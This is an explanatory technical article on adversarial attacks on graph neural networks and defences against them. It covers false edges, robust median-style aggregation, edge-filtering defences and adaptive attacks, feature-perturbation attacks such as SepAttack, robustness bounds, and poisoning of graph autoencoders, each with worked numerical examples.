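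## How false edges distort node representations

Message passing usually takes some form of average over a node's neighbours, and a false edge adds one more value to that average. In *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) use this view to connect attacks on edges with the old statistical question of how far a few bad data points can move an average.

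Suppose that positive values stand for one class and negative values for another. A node has the value +1, and so do its two neighbours. An attacker then connects it to k nodes of the other class, each with the value −1. If a layer takes the plain average over the node and all its neighbours, the result is

(3 − k) / (3 + k).

The average falls from 1 to 0.5 with one false neighbour, 0.2 with two and 0 with three. A fourth makes it negative (−0.14), so the node looks like a member of the other class. The first false edge lowers the average most, because each later one adds to an average that already includes more values.

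The average of a node with twenty neighbours of its own class is much harder to change. One false neighbour lowers it only to 0.91, and four lower it to 0.68. The attacker needs 22 to make it negative. In general, a node with d neighbours of its own class needs d + 2 false ones for its average to become negative, since the average also includes the node's own value.

In a GCN, unlike in this example, the weights depend on degree, so a false neighbour of degree 4 has twice the weight of one of degree 16. Training also sets the boundary between the classes, which need not be at zero.

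With a second layer, the damage spreads to nodes that have no false edges. Suppose a false edge joins a triangle of nodes with value +1 to a triangle of nodes with value −1. One layer of plain averaging lowers the positive node on the false edge to 0.5 and leaves the other two nodes in its triangle at 1. The second layer lowers those two nodes to 0.83.

### Vulnerability and degree

In their May 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues found a strong link between a node's degree and its vulnerability. Nettack's success rate of about 30% against an undefended GCN on Cora, with one change per target, averages over papers with few and many neighbours. For the targets with the most neighbours, misclassification rates were only 5% to 28% across the attacks and citation graphs, even though none of the models had a defence.

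They also broke down the results by the exact number of neighbours, averaging over four undefended models and three strong attacks:

| Neighbours | Misclassified on Cora (%) | Misclassified on Citeseer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 84 |
| 3 | 79 | 71 |
| 5 | 61 | 47 |
| 10 | 31 | 35 |
| 12 | 47 | 19 |
| 15 | 18 | 1 |

The rates for nodes with few neighbours are so far above 30% that they presumably include attacks allowed more than one change. The rise at twelve neighbours on Cora is probably due to chance, since the standard deviation there is 41 points.

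The real decline is gradual, whereas in the averaging example an attacker with five changes could flip every node with up to three neighbours and no others. One reason is that real neighbourhoods contain a mixture of classes. If a node at +1 has ten neighbours at +1 and ten at −1, the neighbours cancel out, and only the node's own value keeps the average above zero, at about 0.05. Two false neighbours are then enough to make the average negative, compared with 22 if all twenty neighbours were at +1.

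Random errors in the edges can also make neighbours' features cancel out. *Node Feature Kernels Increase Graph Convolutional Network Robustness* (Seddik, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2022) analysed a GCN layer with random weights on artificial graphs with two classes. As the edges became less informative about the classes, message passing diluted the information in the node features. With completely random edges, the GCN no longer benefited from the features. In experiments on six real graphs, a GCN on a perturbed graph could do significantly worse than a network that used only the features.

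Giving a node's own value a separate weight can limit this loss. If that value counts for half and the average of the neighbours for the other half, the node in the first example gets 2/(2 + k). With four false neighbours this is 0.33 instead of −0.14, and no number of neighbours at −1 can make it negative. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) proved in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* that, for a simplified linear model, such a layer reduces the damage from a harmful edge change on homophilous graphs. The protection depends on the node's own features being correct and informative. In Cora, the words alone identify a paper's topic little more than half the time.

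### The mean and the median

So far the false neighbours had values no more extreme than the true ones. If a single false neighbour has the value −10, the average in the first example drops from 1 to −1.75. The median of the same four values (−10, 1, 1 and 1) is still 1. The table compares the two for different numbers of false neighbours:

| False neighbours | Mean, values of −1 | Median, values of −1 | Mean, values of −10 | Median, values of −10 |
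|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | −1.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1 | −3.40 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −4.50 | −4.50 |
| 4 | −0.14 | −1 | −5.29 | −10 |

Statisticians describe this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of values that someone must replace to move the result arbitrarily far. Replacing one value is enough to move the mean this way, so its breakdown point approaches zero as the number of values grows. The median's breakdown point is about one half, the highest possible for estimators of this kind.

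Robust aggregation replaces the average in message passing with something closer to a median. A node's representation is a vector, so there is no single order in which to sort the neighbours. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann therefore started from the medoid, the vector in the group with the smallest total distance to all the others. Choosing one vector outright would make training by gradient descent difficult. Their Soft Medoid instead takes a weighted average in which vector i has a weight proportional to

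exp(−Dᵢ/T),

where Dᵢ is its total distance to the other vectors. A low temperature T gives almost exactly the medoid, and a very high one gives the mean. For the values 1, 1, 1 and −10, the total distances are 11, 11, 11 and 33. With T = 10, the false neighbour gets less than 4% of the weight and the result is 0.61, compared with −1.75 for the mean. If the false value is −1, the result is 0.63. The false neighbour's greater distance costs it nearly all the extra influence that its larger value would otherwise bring.

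Geisler and colleagues proved that the Soft Medoid has a breakdown point of about one half at any fixed temperature. In a GCN, where neighbours have different weights, its output stays bounded as long as the false neighbours have less total weight than the true values.

The breakdown point assumes that false values can be as extreme as the attacker likes. An attacker who only adds edges must choose from existing nodes, and Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how extreme the values can be. Even so, in an example where Nettack added the edges, false neighbours made up about 25% of the inputs and moved the average outside the region spanned by the true neighbours. Real attacks therefore seem to fall between the two cases in the table.

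When all values are +1 or −1, the mean and the median change sign at the same number of false neighbours. The median keeps the representation unchanged up to that point, which helps later layers, but a classifier that uses only the sign would do no better with the median than with the mean.

A bounded result can still be on the wrong side of the class boundary. In their later work on large graphs, Geisler and colleagues applied a soft version of the median to each coordinate separately. They note that the median of a coordinate stays within the range of the true values as long as fewer than half of the inputs are false. If a node and one neighbour have the value +1 and another true neighbour has −1, that range already includes both classes. Adding two false neighbours at −1 then changes the median from +1 to −1, although only two of the five inputs are false. Robust aggregation helps least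 when a node has few neighbours or neighbours from different classes.

### Statistical marks of false edges

If false edges differ measurably from true ones, a defender might remove them before averaging. Researchers have found several such differences, the simplest being that a false edge often joins nodes with very different features. Jaccard-GCN, a defence described in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, removes edges between nodes whose features overlap too little, such as papers with almost no words in common.

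Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *GJDNet* that a few unusual neighbours can skew the distribution of similarities between a node and its neighbours. If most neighbours closely resemble the node and one or two hardly resemble it at all, the distribution has a long tail on the low side. Their method measures this skewness and uses it to filter neighbours.

Another sign of a false edge is an increase in the rank of the adjacency matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows. If each node in the two triangles also has a self-loop, all three nodes of a triangle have the same row, so the matrix has only two different rows and a rank of 2. The false edge between the triangles gives each of the two nodes it connects a distinct row, which raises the rank to 4.

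The same change appears in the matrix's spectrum. A singular value decomposition expresses a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength. The original matrix has two patterns of strength 3, one for each triangle. With the false edge it has four, with strengths of 3.41, 2.73, 0.73 and 0.59. The two strong patterns mostly describe the triangles, and the two weak ones describe the false edge. In this literature, the weak patterns are called the high-frequency part of the spectrum.

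SVD-GCN, another defence, keeps only the strongest patterns in the graph. If it keeps two in this example, the false edge's weight falls from 1 to 0.56, while the true edges keep weights between 0.97 and 1. The approximation also adds some weak connections. This defence was motivated by the observation that Nettack's changes disproportionately affect the high-frequency part of the graph's spectrum. ProGNN, a third defence, learns a new graph while favouring few edges, low rank and similar features at both ends of each edge.

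*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* argues that researchers often derive these signs of false edges from a single attack, such as Nettack, that was not designed to hide them. An attacker who knows about a filter can restrict the search to edges that pass it. If a defence adds a term to its training loss, the attacker can add the same term to the attack's loss.

It can be easy to add false edges without raising the matrix's rank. In the two triangles, connecting one positive node to all three negative nodes gives a matrix of rank 3, lower than the rank of 4 after a single false edge. If the attacker also deletes that node's two true edges, the rank returns to 2. The graph then consists of one group of two nodes and one of four, and its rank doesn't reveal the attack. Against SVD-GCN, the adaptive attack in the same paper favours edges that align with the strong patterns, because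 the approximation keeps them.

Attackers who add new nodes can also avoid the similarity mark. Kohli and Sikdar describe earlier attacks of this kind that still succeeded after the attacker matched the new nodes to the homophily of their surroundings.

Still, making a false neighbour more similar to its target can weaken an attack. In the first example, a false neighbour with the value −0.2 looks more like its target than one with −1, but it lowers the average only from 1 to 0.7, and the attacker would need 16 of them to make the average negative. Zhu and colleagues proved for their simplified model that an edge change on a homophilous graph harms the target only if it reduces homophily, by adding an edge between classes or removing one within a class. This suggests that dissimilarity is not specific to one attack. But the theorem concerns classes, and a defender does not know the classes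 of most nodes. Two papers on different topics can share many words, and a false edge between them would pass a filter based on features.

### Homophilous and heterophilous graphs

Under heterophily, true edges also join dissimilar nodes, so dissimilarity no longer suggests that an edge is false. Cui and colleagues report that attacks add edges between dissimilar nodes in homophilous graphs and between similar nodes in heterophilous ones. If nodes at +1 normally have neighbours at −1, a model can learn to treat negative neighbours as evidence for the positive class. A false neighbour at +1 then misleads the model even though it belongs to the same class as the node it is joined to.

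In the theory of Zhu and colleagues, this reversal happens only when both nodes have many neighbours and homophily is very low. With five classes and ten neighbours for each node, a harmful change increases homophily only if fewer than 4% of the edges join nodes of the same class. With a hundred neighbours each, the limit rises to about 18%. If either node has few neighbours, edges between classes remain the harmful ones. Cui and colleagues measured the similarity of features, not classes, which may explain part of the difference.

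The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues includes three citation graphs and two heterophilous graphs of linked Wikipedia pages, Squirrel and Chameleon. With one change per target, the misclassification rate averaged over all seven attacks was 33.96% on the heterophilous graphs and 27.78% on the citation graphs. With five changes, the rates were 46.86% and 52.21%, respectively. Ngo and colleagues conclude that the first change matters more under heterophily and that further changes add more under homophily.

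The reversal comes largely from two attacks, Nettack and GOttack, that mostly fail on the heterophilous graphs. GOttack selects edges using the nodes' positions in small structural patterns. Nettack was the strongest attack on the citation graphs, but as an evasion attack on Squirrel it made the GCN misclassify only 1.9% of the targets with one change and 2.1% with five. Without these two attacks, the average on the heterophilous graphs is about 41% with one change and 57% with five.

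The overall averages also cover different models, because some were too slow to test on the heterophilous graphs. A fairer comparison uses the same model and the same attacks on both kinds of graph. The last two rows below average the benchmark's results for a GCN under poisoning, leaving out Nettack and GOttack:

| Comparison | One change (%) | Five changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks and models, homophilous | 27.8 | 52.2 |
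| All attacks and models, heterophilous | 34.0 | 46.9 |
| GCN, five attacks, homophilous | 28.0 | 54.0 |
| GCN, five attacks, heterophilous | 54.6 | 67.6 |

In this comparison, the GCN is more vulnerable on the heterophilous graphs at both budgets. It is unclear why Nettack fails on these graphs. Its linear surrogate cannot be the whole reason, because SGA also uses one and made the GCN misclassify 52% of the targets on Squirrel with a single change.

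Even without the two attacks, extra changes add less on the heterophilous graphs: 13 points, compared with 26 on the citation graphs. The averaging example suggests a reason. Squirrel has roughly 80 neighbours per node and Cora about four. In Squirrel, the first change may flip the nodes whose neighbours nearly cancel out, while the remaining nodes have so many neighbours that four more changes hardly matter. In Cora, five false edges outnumber most papers' true neighbours, so each additional change can flip more nodes. (By the stricter definition of Gosch and colleagues, some of those changed predictions would no longer count as mistakes.)

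Ngo and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their two heterophilous graphs, both from Wikipedia, have far more neighbours per node than the citation graphs, so the results cannot separate the effect of heterophily from that of degree.

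## How altered node features spread through a graph

Altered features spread along the graph's true edges, so an attacker can change how a GCN classifies one paper by editing another. Suppose an attacker replaces "neuron" with "prime" in paper 1 of the five-paper graph. With one layer, paper 3's "neuron" signal falls from 0.827 to 0.539 and its "prime" signal rises from 0.289 to 0.577, so the GCN misclassifies paper 3 as number theory. The earlier attack, which changed two edges, gave the same values. The GCN still classifies paper 1 correctly, because the "neuron" signal from papers 2 and 3 outweighs paper 1's own "prime".

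The same edit to paper 3 would fail, because its "neuron" signal (0.577) would stay above its "prime" signal (0.539). The layer gives paper 3's own features a weight of 0.25, compared with 0.289 for those of paper 1, which has fewer neighbours.

### How far a change reaches

Without the ReLU steps, as in Nettack's surrogate, a GCN with L layers computes Â^L X W before the softmax, where W is the product of the layers' weight matrices. If an attacker adds ΔX to the features, the output becomes Â^L (X + ΔX) W. Subtracting the original output leaves

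Â^L ΔX W.

The entry of Â^L for nodes i and j is the weight with which j's features reach i's output. It is zero if the nodes are more than L steps apart and positive otherwise. A change to paper 5 reaches the five papers with these weights:

| Layers | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Paper 4 | Paper 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.408 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.340 | 0.417 |
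| 3 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.128 | 0.318 | 0.347 |

In a method by Finkelshtein and colleagues, the attacker makes a network misclassify a target by editing the attributes of just one chosen node. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes it but calls it unrealistic, since editing an existing node requires a high level of access. Its own attack adds a new node instead.

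### The separation principle

*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) works out which feature change ΔX moves the linearised output furthest, subject to ‖ΔX‖ ≤ b. Here ‖ΔX‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of ΔX. The derivation below measures the output change with this norm too. The paper uses a different norm for the output, but the same feature change is optimal under both.

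1. Write ΔX as a sum of patterns over the nodes, using the eigenvectors vᵢ of Â, each combined with a feature vector εᵢ. The patterns are perpendicular and have length one, so the budget becomes Σᵢ ‖εᵢ‖² ≤ b².
2. Each layer multiplies pattern i by a fixed number ηᵢ, its eigenvalue. The total squared change in the output is therefore Σᵢ ηᵢ²ᴸ ‖Wᵀεᵢ‖².
3. No ηᵢ is larger than 1 in size. The weights stretch a feature vector by at most s, the largest singular value of W, and they do so along a particular direction w. The total is therefore at most s²b².
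4. The attacker reaches this limit by spending the whole budget on a pattern with η = 1 and pointing every node's change along w.
5. The pattern with entries √dᵢ has η = 1, where dᵢ is the number of neighbours plus one for the self-loop. Node i receives √dⱼ/√(dᵢdⱼ) = 1/√dᵢ from itself and from each neighbour. These dᵢ equal terms add up to √dᵢ, so message passing leaves the pattern unchanged.

The worst change is therefore

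ΔX* = b v wᵀ, with vᵢ = √(dᵢ / Σⱼ dⱼ).

Mafi and colleagues call this the separation principle, because the graph alone determines v and the weights alone determine w. The number of layers affects w but not v.

Consider a star with one hub and three leaves. The hub has d = 4 and each leaf has d = 2, which gives a total of 10. The graph factor is √(4/10) = 0.632 for the hub and √(2/10) = 0.447 for each leaf. The next table compares this with other ways to spend the same budget on a two-layer network, always along w:

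| Change to the nodes | Hub | Leaves | Output change (share of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to √d | 0.632 | 0.447, 0.447, 0.447 | 1.00 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Hub only | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.63 |
| One leaf only | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.49 |
| Equal size, mixed signs | 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.23 |

Making larger changes to the hub adds only about 1% compared with making equal changes to all nodes. Changing many nodes with the same sign matters far more, because opposite changes cancel when a layer averages them.

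### Attacks on one node

An attacker with a single target t only needs to raise the score of a wrong class c′ relative to the true class c. In the linearised network, raising feature k of node u by one changes this difference by

[Â^L]ₜᵤ (W_kc′ − W_kc).

The first factor is the weight with which u reaches the target, and the second is how strongly the feature favours the wrong class. SepAttack, the method of Mafi and colleagues, ranks all possible edits by this product and makes the best ones. Mafi and colleagues compared it with Nettack, limited to feature changes, and with IG-Attack, which averages gradients over several steps. With five changes per target, the attacks succeeded on these shares of targets:

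| Graph and nodes edited | SepAttack (%) | Nettack (%) | IG-Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, target itself | 23.0 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| Cora, neighbours only | 19.0 | 16.5 | – |
| Citeseer, target itself | 19.5 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
| Citeseer, neighbours only | 15.5 | 10.0 | – |

Each figure covers 40 targets in five runs, or 200 attacks. The 3.5-point lead over Nettack on Cora amounts to seven attacks, and the paper gives no error bars for it. The nine-point lead on Citeseer is more convincing. SepAttack takes about 5 milliseconds per target on Cora, compared with 352 for Nettack.

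Zügner and colleagues already used the same product in 2018 to find Nettack's best feature change, so the separation itself probably does not explain SepAttack's higher success rate. A more likely reason is that SepAttack uses the weights of the model under attack, while Nettack normally trains its own surrogate. Nettack's co-occurrence test also limits which words it can add, although it can delete any word.

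The second factor is the same for every target with the same pair of classes, so the same few words should be useful to an attacker across those targets. Nettack's choices on Cora-ML fit this. For each class, the ten words it changed most often accounted for roughly half of all its feature changes.

Word changes are weak compared with edge changes. Zügner and colleagues found that edge changes moved the surrogate model's scores more than feature changes did. Combining both worked best, and flipping a prediction then took around three changes. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, five edge changes flipped about half of the targets on the citation graphs. Five word changes flipped less than a quarter, though the protocols differ.

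### Attacks on every node

Mafi and colleagues also tested the full formula, which changes all nodes at once. With b = 10, the features of an average Cora-ML paper move by about 0.19. The table gives the resulting drop in a GCN's accuracy for SepAttack, for a single gradient step of the same size, and for projected gradient descent (PGD) with 40 steps:

| Graph | Features | SepAttack (points) | One gradient step (points) | PGD (points) |
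|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Binary | 17.2 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| Citeseer | Binary | 12.5 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| Cora-ML | Continuous | 57.4 | 50.0 | 76.2 |
| PubMed | Continuous | 43.7 | 47.8 | 64.1 |

PGD did more damage on all four graphs, although SepAttack uses ΔX*, the change that provably alters the output most. A larger output change does not necessarily cause more errors. ΔX* moves every node's output in the same direction, by an amount proportional to √dᵢ. A large enough change pushes all papers towards the same class, so papers that already belong to that class stay correct. PGD can instead push each paper away from its own class.

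The two measures can differ greatly. If a paper in the graph has no citation links, its only edge is its self-loop, which passes on its features at full strength. Using the whole budget on that paper changes the output exactly as much as ΔX* does, but it can change only one prediction. Kohli and Sikdar acknowledge the same weakness in PEANUT, which also maximises the output change.

The results for Cora and Citeseer need another qualification. In both graphs a word is either present or absent, but this test used fractional changes, which no real edit could produce. (The tests on single targets used whole words.)

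Mafi and colleagues also tested the attack with one factor at a time replaced by a random vector. Accuracy on Cora-ML was 85.5% without an attack. It was 85.4% with the correct graph factor and a random feature direction, 74.3% with the correct feature direction w and random amounts at each node, and 28.1% with both correct factors.

This comparison appears to overstate how much degree matters, because the random amounts had random signs and neighbouring changes partly cancelled. When Mafi and colleagues gave all nodes equal amounts with the same sign, the attack was only 3 to 10 points weaker than with amounts proportional to √d. The same pattern holds for the star.

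### Transfer to other architectures

The graph factor depends only on the number of neighbours, so it is the same for every model trained on the same graph. A change computed on one model should therefore work on another if their weights share the direction w. To test this, Mafi and colleagues computed changes on a GCN and applied them to four other architectures: GAT, GraphSAGE, APPNP and JKNet.

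On Cora-ML and PubMed, with continuous features, the other models lost 97% to 104% as much accuracy as the GCN. PGD and the single gradient step transferred about equally well, so this result does not depend on the separation principle. On Cora and Citeseer, the other models lost only 20% to 73% as much accuracy as the GCN under SepAttack, and 64% to 92% as much under PGD. The SepAttack range comes from the detailed results; the paper's text gives 21% to 69%.

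Mafi and colleagues conclude that models share the direction w on the continuous graphs but not on the binary ones. They infer this from the transfer rates and do not compare the directions directly. PGD may transfer better because it does not depend on a single direction.

### When the attacker controls only a few nodes

The formula for ΔX* assumes that the attacker can edit every node. When the attacker can edit only some nodes, Mafi and colleagues keep the formula's proportions between the changes to those nodes. This did more damage than equal or random changes when the attacker controlled 100 random nodes, but they have no proof that it is the best choice.

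Ma, Ding and Mei (2020) had already studied a stricter case in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, where the attacker may edit only 1% of the nodes and none of those with the most neighbours, just as someone with a few fake accounts cannot edit a celebrity's profile. The attacker knows the graph but not the model's weights or outputs, and adds the same small vector to the features of every chosen node.

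*Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021), a follow-up, gives the example of someone who hacks a few users' accounts and changes their demographic data so that a recommender system shows political content to other users.

Ma and colleagues choose the nodes by imagining a walker who starts at any node and at each step stays or moves to a neighbour, with the same probability for staying as for each neighbour. A node's score is the probability that the walk ends at that node, summed over all starting nodes. After two steps in the star, the hub scores 1.56 and each leaf 0.81. For long walks the scores approach 1.6 and 0.8, which are proportional to d.

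Under simplifying assumptions, Ma and colleagues proved that editing a node raises the expected loss in proportion to this score. On Citeseer, a GCN's loss rose almost linearly with the size of the changes, but its accuracy soon stopped falling. Nodes with high scores tend to affect the same neighbours, so an attacker who picks the nodes with the highest scores keeps affecting nodes that the model already misclassifies.

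They therefore corrected the scores. After each choice, the attacker rules out the chosen node's neighbours and stops counting papers whose classification it has probably already flipped. The next table shows accuracy on Cora after edits to about 27 papers. The attacker cannot edit the tenth of papers with the most neighbours. The second model in the table is a jumping knowledge network (JKNet), which combines the outputs of all its layers.

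| Choice of nodes | GCN, two layers (%) | JKNet, seven layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Random | 81.3 | 68.8 |
| Highest scores | 79.5 | 71.2 |
| Corrected scores | 78.5 | 52.7 |

On JKNet, choosing nodes by the uncorrected scores did less damage than choosing them at random. The much larger losses on JKNet are consistent with a change being able to travel seven steps there, compared with two in the other model, although the models also differ in other ways.

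The attack depended partly on the model. Ma and colleagues used the model's gradients, averaged over all nodes, to choose which 2% of features to change. The gradients replaced an attacker's knowledge of the subject, because the individual features in the benchmark have no readable meaning.

### Why hubs spread changes but resist false edges

Nodes with many neighbours are good targets for an attacker who alters features, because they send information to many other nodes. Their own predictions are hard to flip with false edges, however, because these depend on the information they receive from all their neighbours.

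Suppose all four nodes of the star have the value +1 and a layer takes plain averages. If an attacker changes the hub to −1, every leaf's average falls from 1 to 0, because each leaf averages only its own value and the hub's. Changing one leaf to −1 does not affect the other two leaves. A false edge changes the hub's average less than a leaf's, because the hub already averages over more true values.

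In one layer of a GCN, node j reaches its neighbour i with weight 1/√(dᵢdⱼ). A neighbour with few edges therefore influences a single target more than a hub does, which makes it the better node to edit. This is why editing paper 1 worked at the start. A hub's advantage is that it reaches many nodes at once.

Hubs are also vulnerable to false edges if the attacker's budget grows with their number of neighbours. Zügner and colleagues allowed Nettack two more changes than the target had neighbours. After the attack, the model correctly classified only 0.3% of targets with one to five neighbours and 5% of those with at least 100.

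### Limits on the output change

The derivation so far leaves out ReLU. On Cora, Citeseer and Cora-ML, SepAttack did more damage to a GCN with ReLU at every budget than the other attacks that use a single feature direction. On PubMed, an equal change to all nodes and features did slightly more damage at the largest budget. ReLU makes the network respond differently to ΔX* and −ΔX*, so SepAttack tries both and keeps the more harmful one.

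Mafi and colleagues also state, incorrectly, that the linearised maximum, sb, is an upper limit on the real network's output change because ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. Suppose a feature x feeds two hidden units with weights 1 and −1, and the output is their sum. Without ReLU the units cancel and the output is always zero, so the linearised maximum is zero. With ReLU the output is |x|, which does change with x. A valid limit has to calculate the largest stretch of each layer's weights separately and multiply the results, because ReLU can prevent layers from cancelling each other.

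Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, used a product of this kind. They define a model's expected vulnerability as the probability that its output moves by more than a threshold t when its features change at random by at most ε. For a GCN, they derive the bound

vulnerability ≤ (ε/t) · ŵ · ‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖.

Here ‖Wₗ‖ measures how much the weights of layer l can stretch a vector, and ŵ is the largest total weight of the paths that start at any one node. The proof first bounds the size of a change's effect by tracing it through the layers. It then applies Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with average a exceeds t with probability at most a/t.

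Expected robustness is an average, so it does not guarantee robustness in the worst case. Abbahaddou and colleagues argue that it does, because the definition covers the worst changes too. But if one change in a million breaks a model, its expected vulnerability is only one in a million, and an attacker will look for that change. In tests by Mafi and colleagues on Cora-ML, a random change with b = 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, while SepAttack lowered it by 57.4 points. The first half of the proof is more useful here, because its limit on the output change applies to every permitted change.

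To lower the bound, Abbahaddou and colleagues keep the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which means that their columns are perpendicular and have length one. Such a matrix does not lengthen any vector. Their model, GCORN, applies the following step a few times to each weight matrix during training:

W ← W (I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

For a single weight of 0.8, the first step gives 0.944 and the second 0.995. For a matrix, the step moves all singular values towards one in the same way. This is only loosely connected to the bound, which measures stretch by row or column sums. For example, a 45-degree rotation is orthonormal and leaves all lengths unchanged, but its stretch by that measure is 1.41.

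Making all the weights smaller would not help. Mafi and colleagues point out that halving them halves the effect of an attack but also halves the gaps between the class scores, so the same attacks succeed. Besides reducing the overall scale, orthonormal weights stretch all the directions they preserve by the same amount, so no single direction w stands out for an attacker to use. Mafi and colleagues' own defence, SepAT, trains the model to keep its output stable under ΔX* and −ΔX*.

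Abbahaddou and colleagues tested GCORN against a PGD attack on the features. They compared it with Parseval regularisation, an older way to encourage orthonormal weights, and with GCN-k, the model of Seddik and colleagues that adds similarities between node features to the adjacency matrix:

| Accuracy under attack (%) | GCN | GCN-k | Parseval | GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 54.1 | 58.3 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
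| Citeseer | 52.3 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| PubMed | 66.1 | 67.3 | 68.9 | 72.3 |
| arXiv | 67.5 | 49.9 | 67.6 | 68.1 |

On Cora, Parseval regularisation improved accuracy by 14.5 points and GCORN by 17, so most of the benefit seems to come from controlling the weights rather than from the particular method. On arXiv, GCORN gained 0.6 points, less than the standard deviation of about one point. GCN-k helped less on the three smaller graphs and lowered accuracy on arXiv, but Seddik and colleagues designed it for unreliable edges, not altered features.

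On clean data, GCORN is almost as accurate as an ordinary GCN, scoring 78.8% on Cora compared with 79.2%. Training on Cora took 4.8 seconds instead of 2.8. Abbahaddou and colleagues also tested GCORN against random feature noise combined with false edges.

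## Why models overfit the perturbed graphs they are trained on

Zügner and Günnemann trained a GCN on a poisoned graph, and it did badly even on the clean one because the false edges had changed its weights. This is one meaning of overfitting to a perturbed graph. The other concerns adversarial training, where a model can appear robust because it has memorised the clean graph, including the nodes used to test it. The two problems have different causes, since a model trained on a poisoned graph was not given the clean one and cannot have memorised it.

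### False edges as reconstruction targets

When a graph autoencoder trains on a graph with a false edge, the encoder passes messages along that edge and the decoder is trained to reproduce it. The derivation below uses the reconstruction loss to calculate the edge's effect as a decoder target, and the relevant experiments follow.

Suppose that an attacker has joined nodes i and j and that the autoencoder trains on the poisoned matrix A′. Counting each pair once, this pair adds −w log pᵢⱼ to the loss, where pᵢⱼ = σ(zᵢ · zⱼ). The gradient with respect to zᵢ is −w(1 − pᵢⱼ)zⱼ. If training could adjust the codes directly, a gradient step of size α would give

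zᵢ ← zᵢ + αw(1 − pᵢⱼ)zⱼ,
zⱼ ← zⱼ + αw(1 − pᵢⱼ)zᵢ.

Each code moves in the direction of the other, so their inner product rises. In the clean graph, the same pair would add −log(1 − pᵢⱼ) to the loss, and the step for zᵢ would be

zᵢ ← zᵢ − αpᵢⱼzⱼ,

which pushes the codes apart.

A common choice for w, the extra weight on existing edges, makes the edges count as much in total as the unconnected pairs:

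w = (N² − 2E) / 2E.

For Cora, with N = 2,708 papers and E = 5,429 links, w is about 674. Many studies of attacks use only Cora's largest connected component, with 2,485 papers and 5,069 links, where w is about 608. The formula counts every edge in A′, so a false edge gets the same weight as a true one.

If two codes are perpendicular and have length one, their edge probability is 0.5. With w = 674 and α = 0.001, one step on a false edge raises it to 0.66. Without the false edge, one step lowers it by less than 0.0003. (Implementations rescale the loss, so only the ratio between the two effects matters.)

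In a real autoencoder, all nodes share the encoder's weights, so training on a false edge affects other nodes as well as its two endpoints. For a one-layer encoder without ReLU, the code of node i is zᵢ = hᵢW, where hᵢ is row i of ÂX. The inner product of two codes is then hᵢMhⱼᵀ, with M = WWᵀ. The entry Mₖₗ measures how much word k in one paper and word l in the other raise the score of an edge between them. A false edge between i and j changes the gradient for this entry by −w(1 − pᵢⱼ)hᵢₖhⱼₗ. In the five-paper graph, a false edge between papers 3 and 5 therefore raises the entry for "neuron" and "prime", which raises the score of every pair that joins the two topics.

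Unconnected pairs with the same words push the score back down. Suppose that the encoder cannot tell the pairs in some group apart and has to give them all the same probability p. If the group contains f edges and m unconnected pairs, the loss is lowest at

p = wf / (wf + m).

There are 10,000 possible pairs between 100 papers on one topic and 100 on another. With w = 674, p is 0.06 if one of these pairs has a false edge, 0.25 if five do and 0.50 if fifteen do. Without the extra weight, p would be only 0.0015 with fifteen false edges.

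In this simple model, the extra weight does not change the order of the groups, because a group with a larger share of edges gets a higher probability whatever the value of w. The AUC depends only on this order, so it would stay the same until the false edges made a group of unrelated pairs as dense as a group of related ones. The weight matters more when someone uses the probabilities themselves, for example to accept every link with a probability above 0.5.

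The masked autoencoder in Shen, Shen and Pan (2025), *Adversarial Contrastive Graph Masked AutoEncoder Against Graph Structure and Feature Dual Attacks*, is also trained to reconstruct the attacked adjacency matrix, but it uses squared error and weights all node pairs equally. At p = 0.5, this loss pulls the endpoints of a false edge together only as strongly as it pushes the endpoints of one unconnected pair apart. GraphMAE has no edge targets, so false edges can affect it only through message passing.

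### Link prediction with false edges

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2023) report the closest experimental test in *Combating Bilateral Edge Noise for Robust Link Prediction*. They added random false edges to both the encoder's input graph and the edges that the model learned to predict. The AUC generally fell further as the number of false edges grew. It fell much more than when the false edges were only in the input or only among the targets, which suggests that false targets do harm beyond the effect of message passing.

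Zhou and colleagues also measured how stable the trained models were by encoding two randomly perturbed copies of a graph and computing the average distance between the two sets of edge representations. An edge's representation is the element-by-element product of its endpoints' codes. On Cora, the distance rose from 0.616 for a model trained on clean data to 0.732 for one trained with 60% false edges, and on Citeseer it rose from 0.445 to 0.696. The representations of different edges also clustered in a few small regions, so they carried less information.

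These results agree with the derivation but do not fully test it. The false edges were random, whereas an attacker would choose harmful ones. The experiment also split the edges into inputs and targets, while in an ordinary graph autoencoder the same false edge is both. Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether the endpoints of false edges moved closer together.

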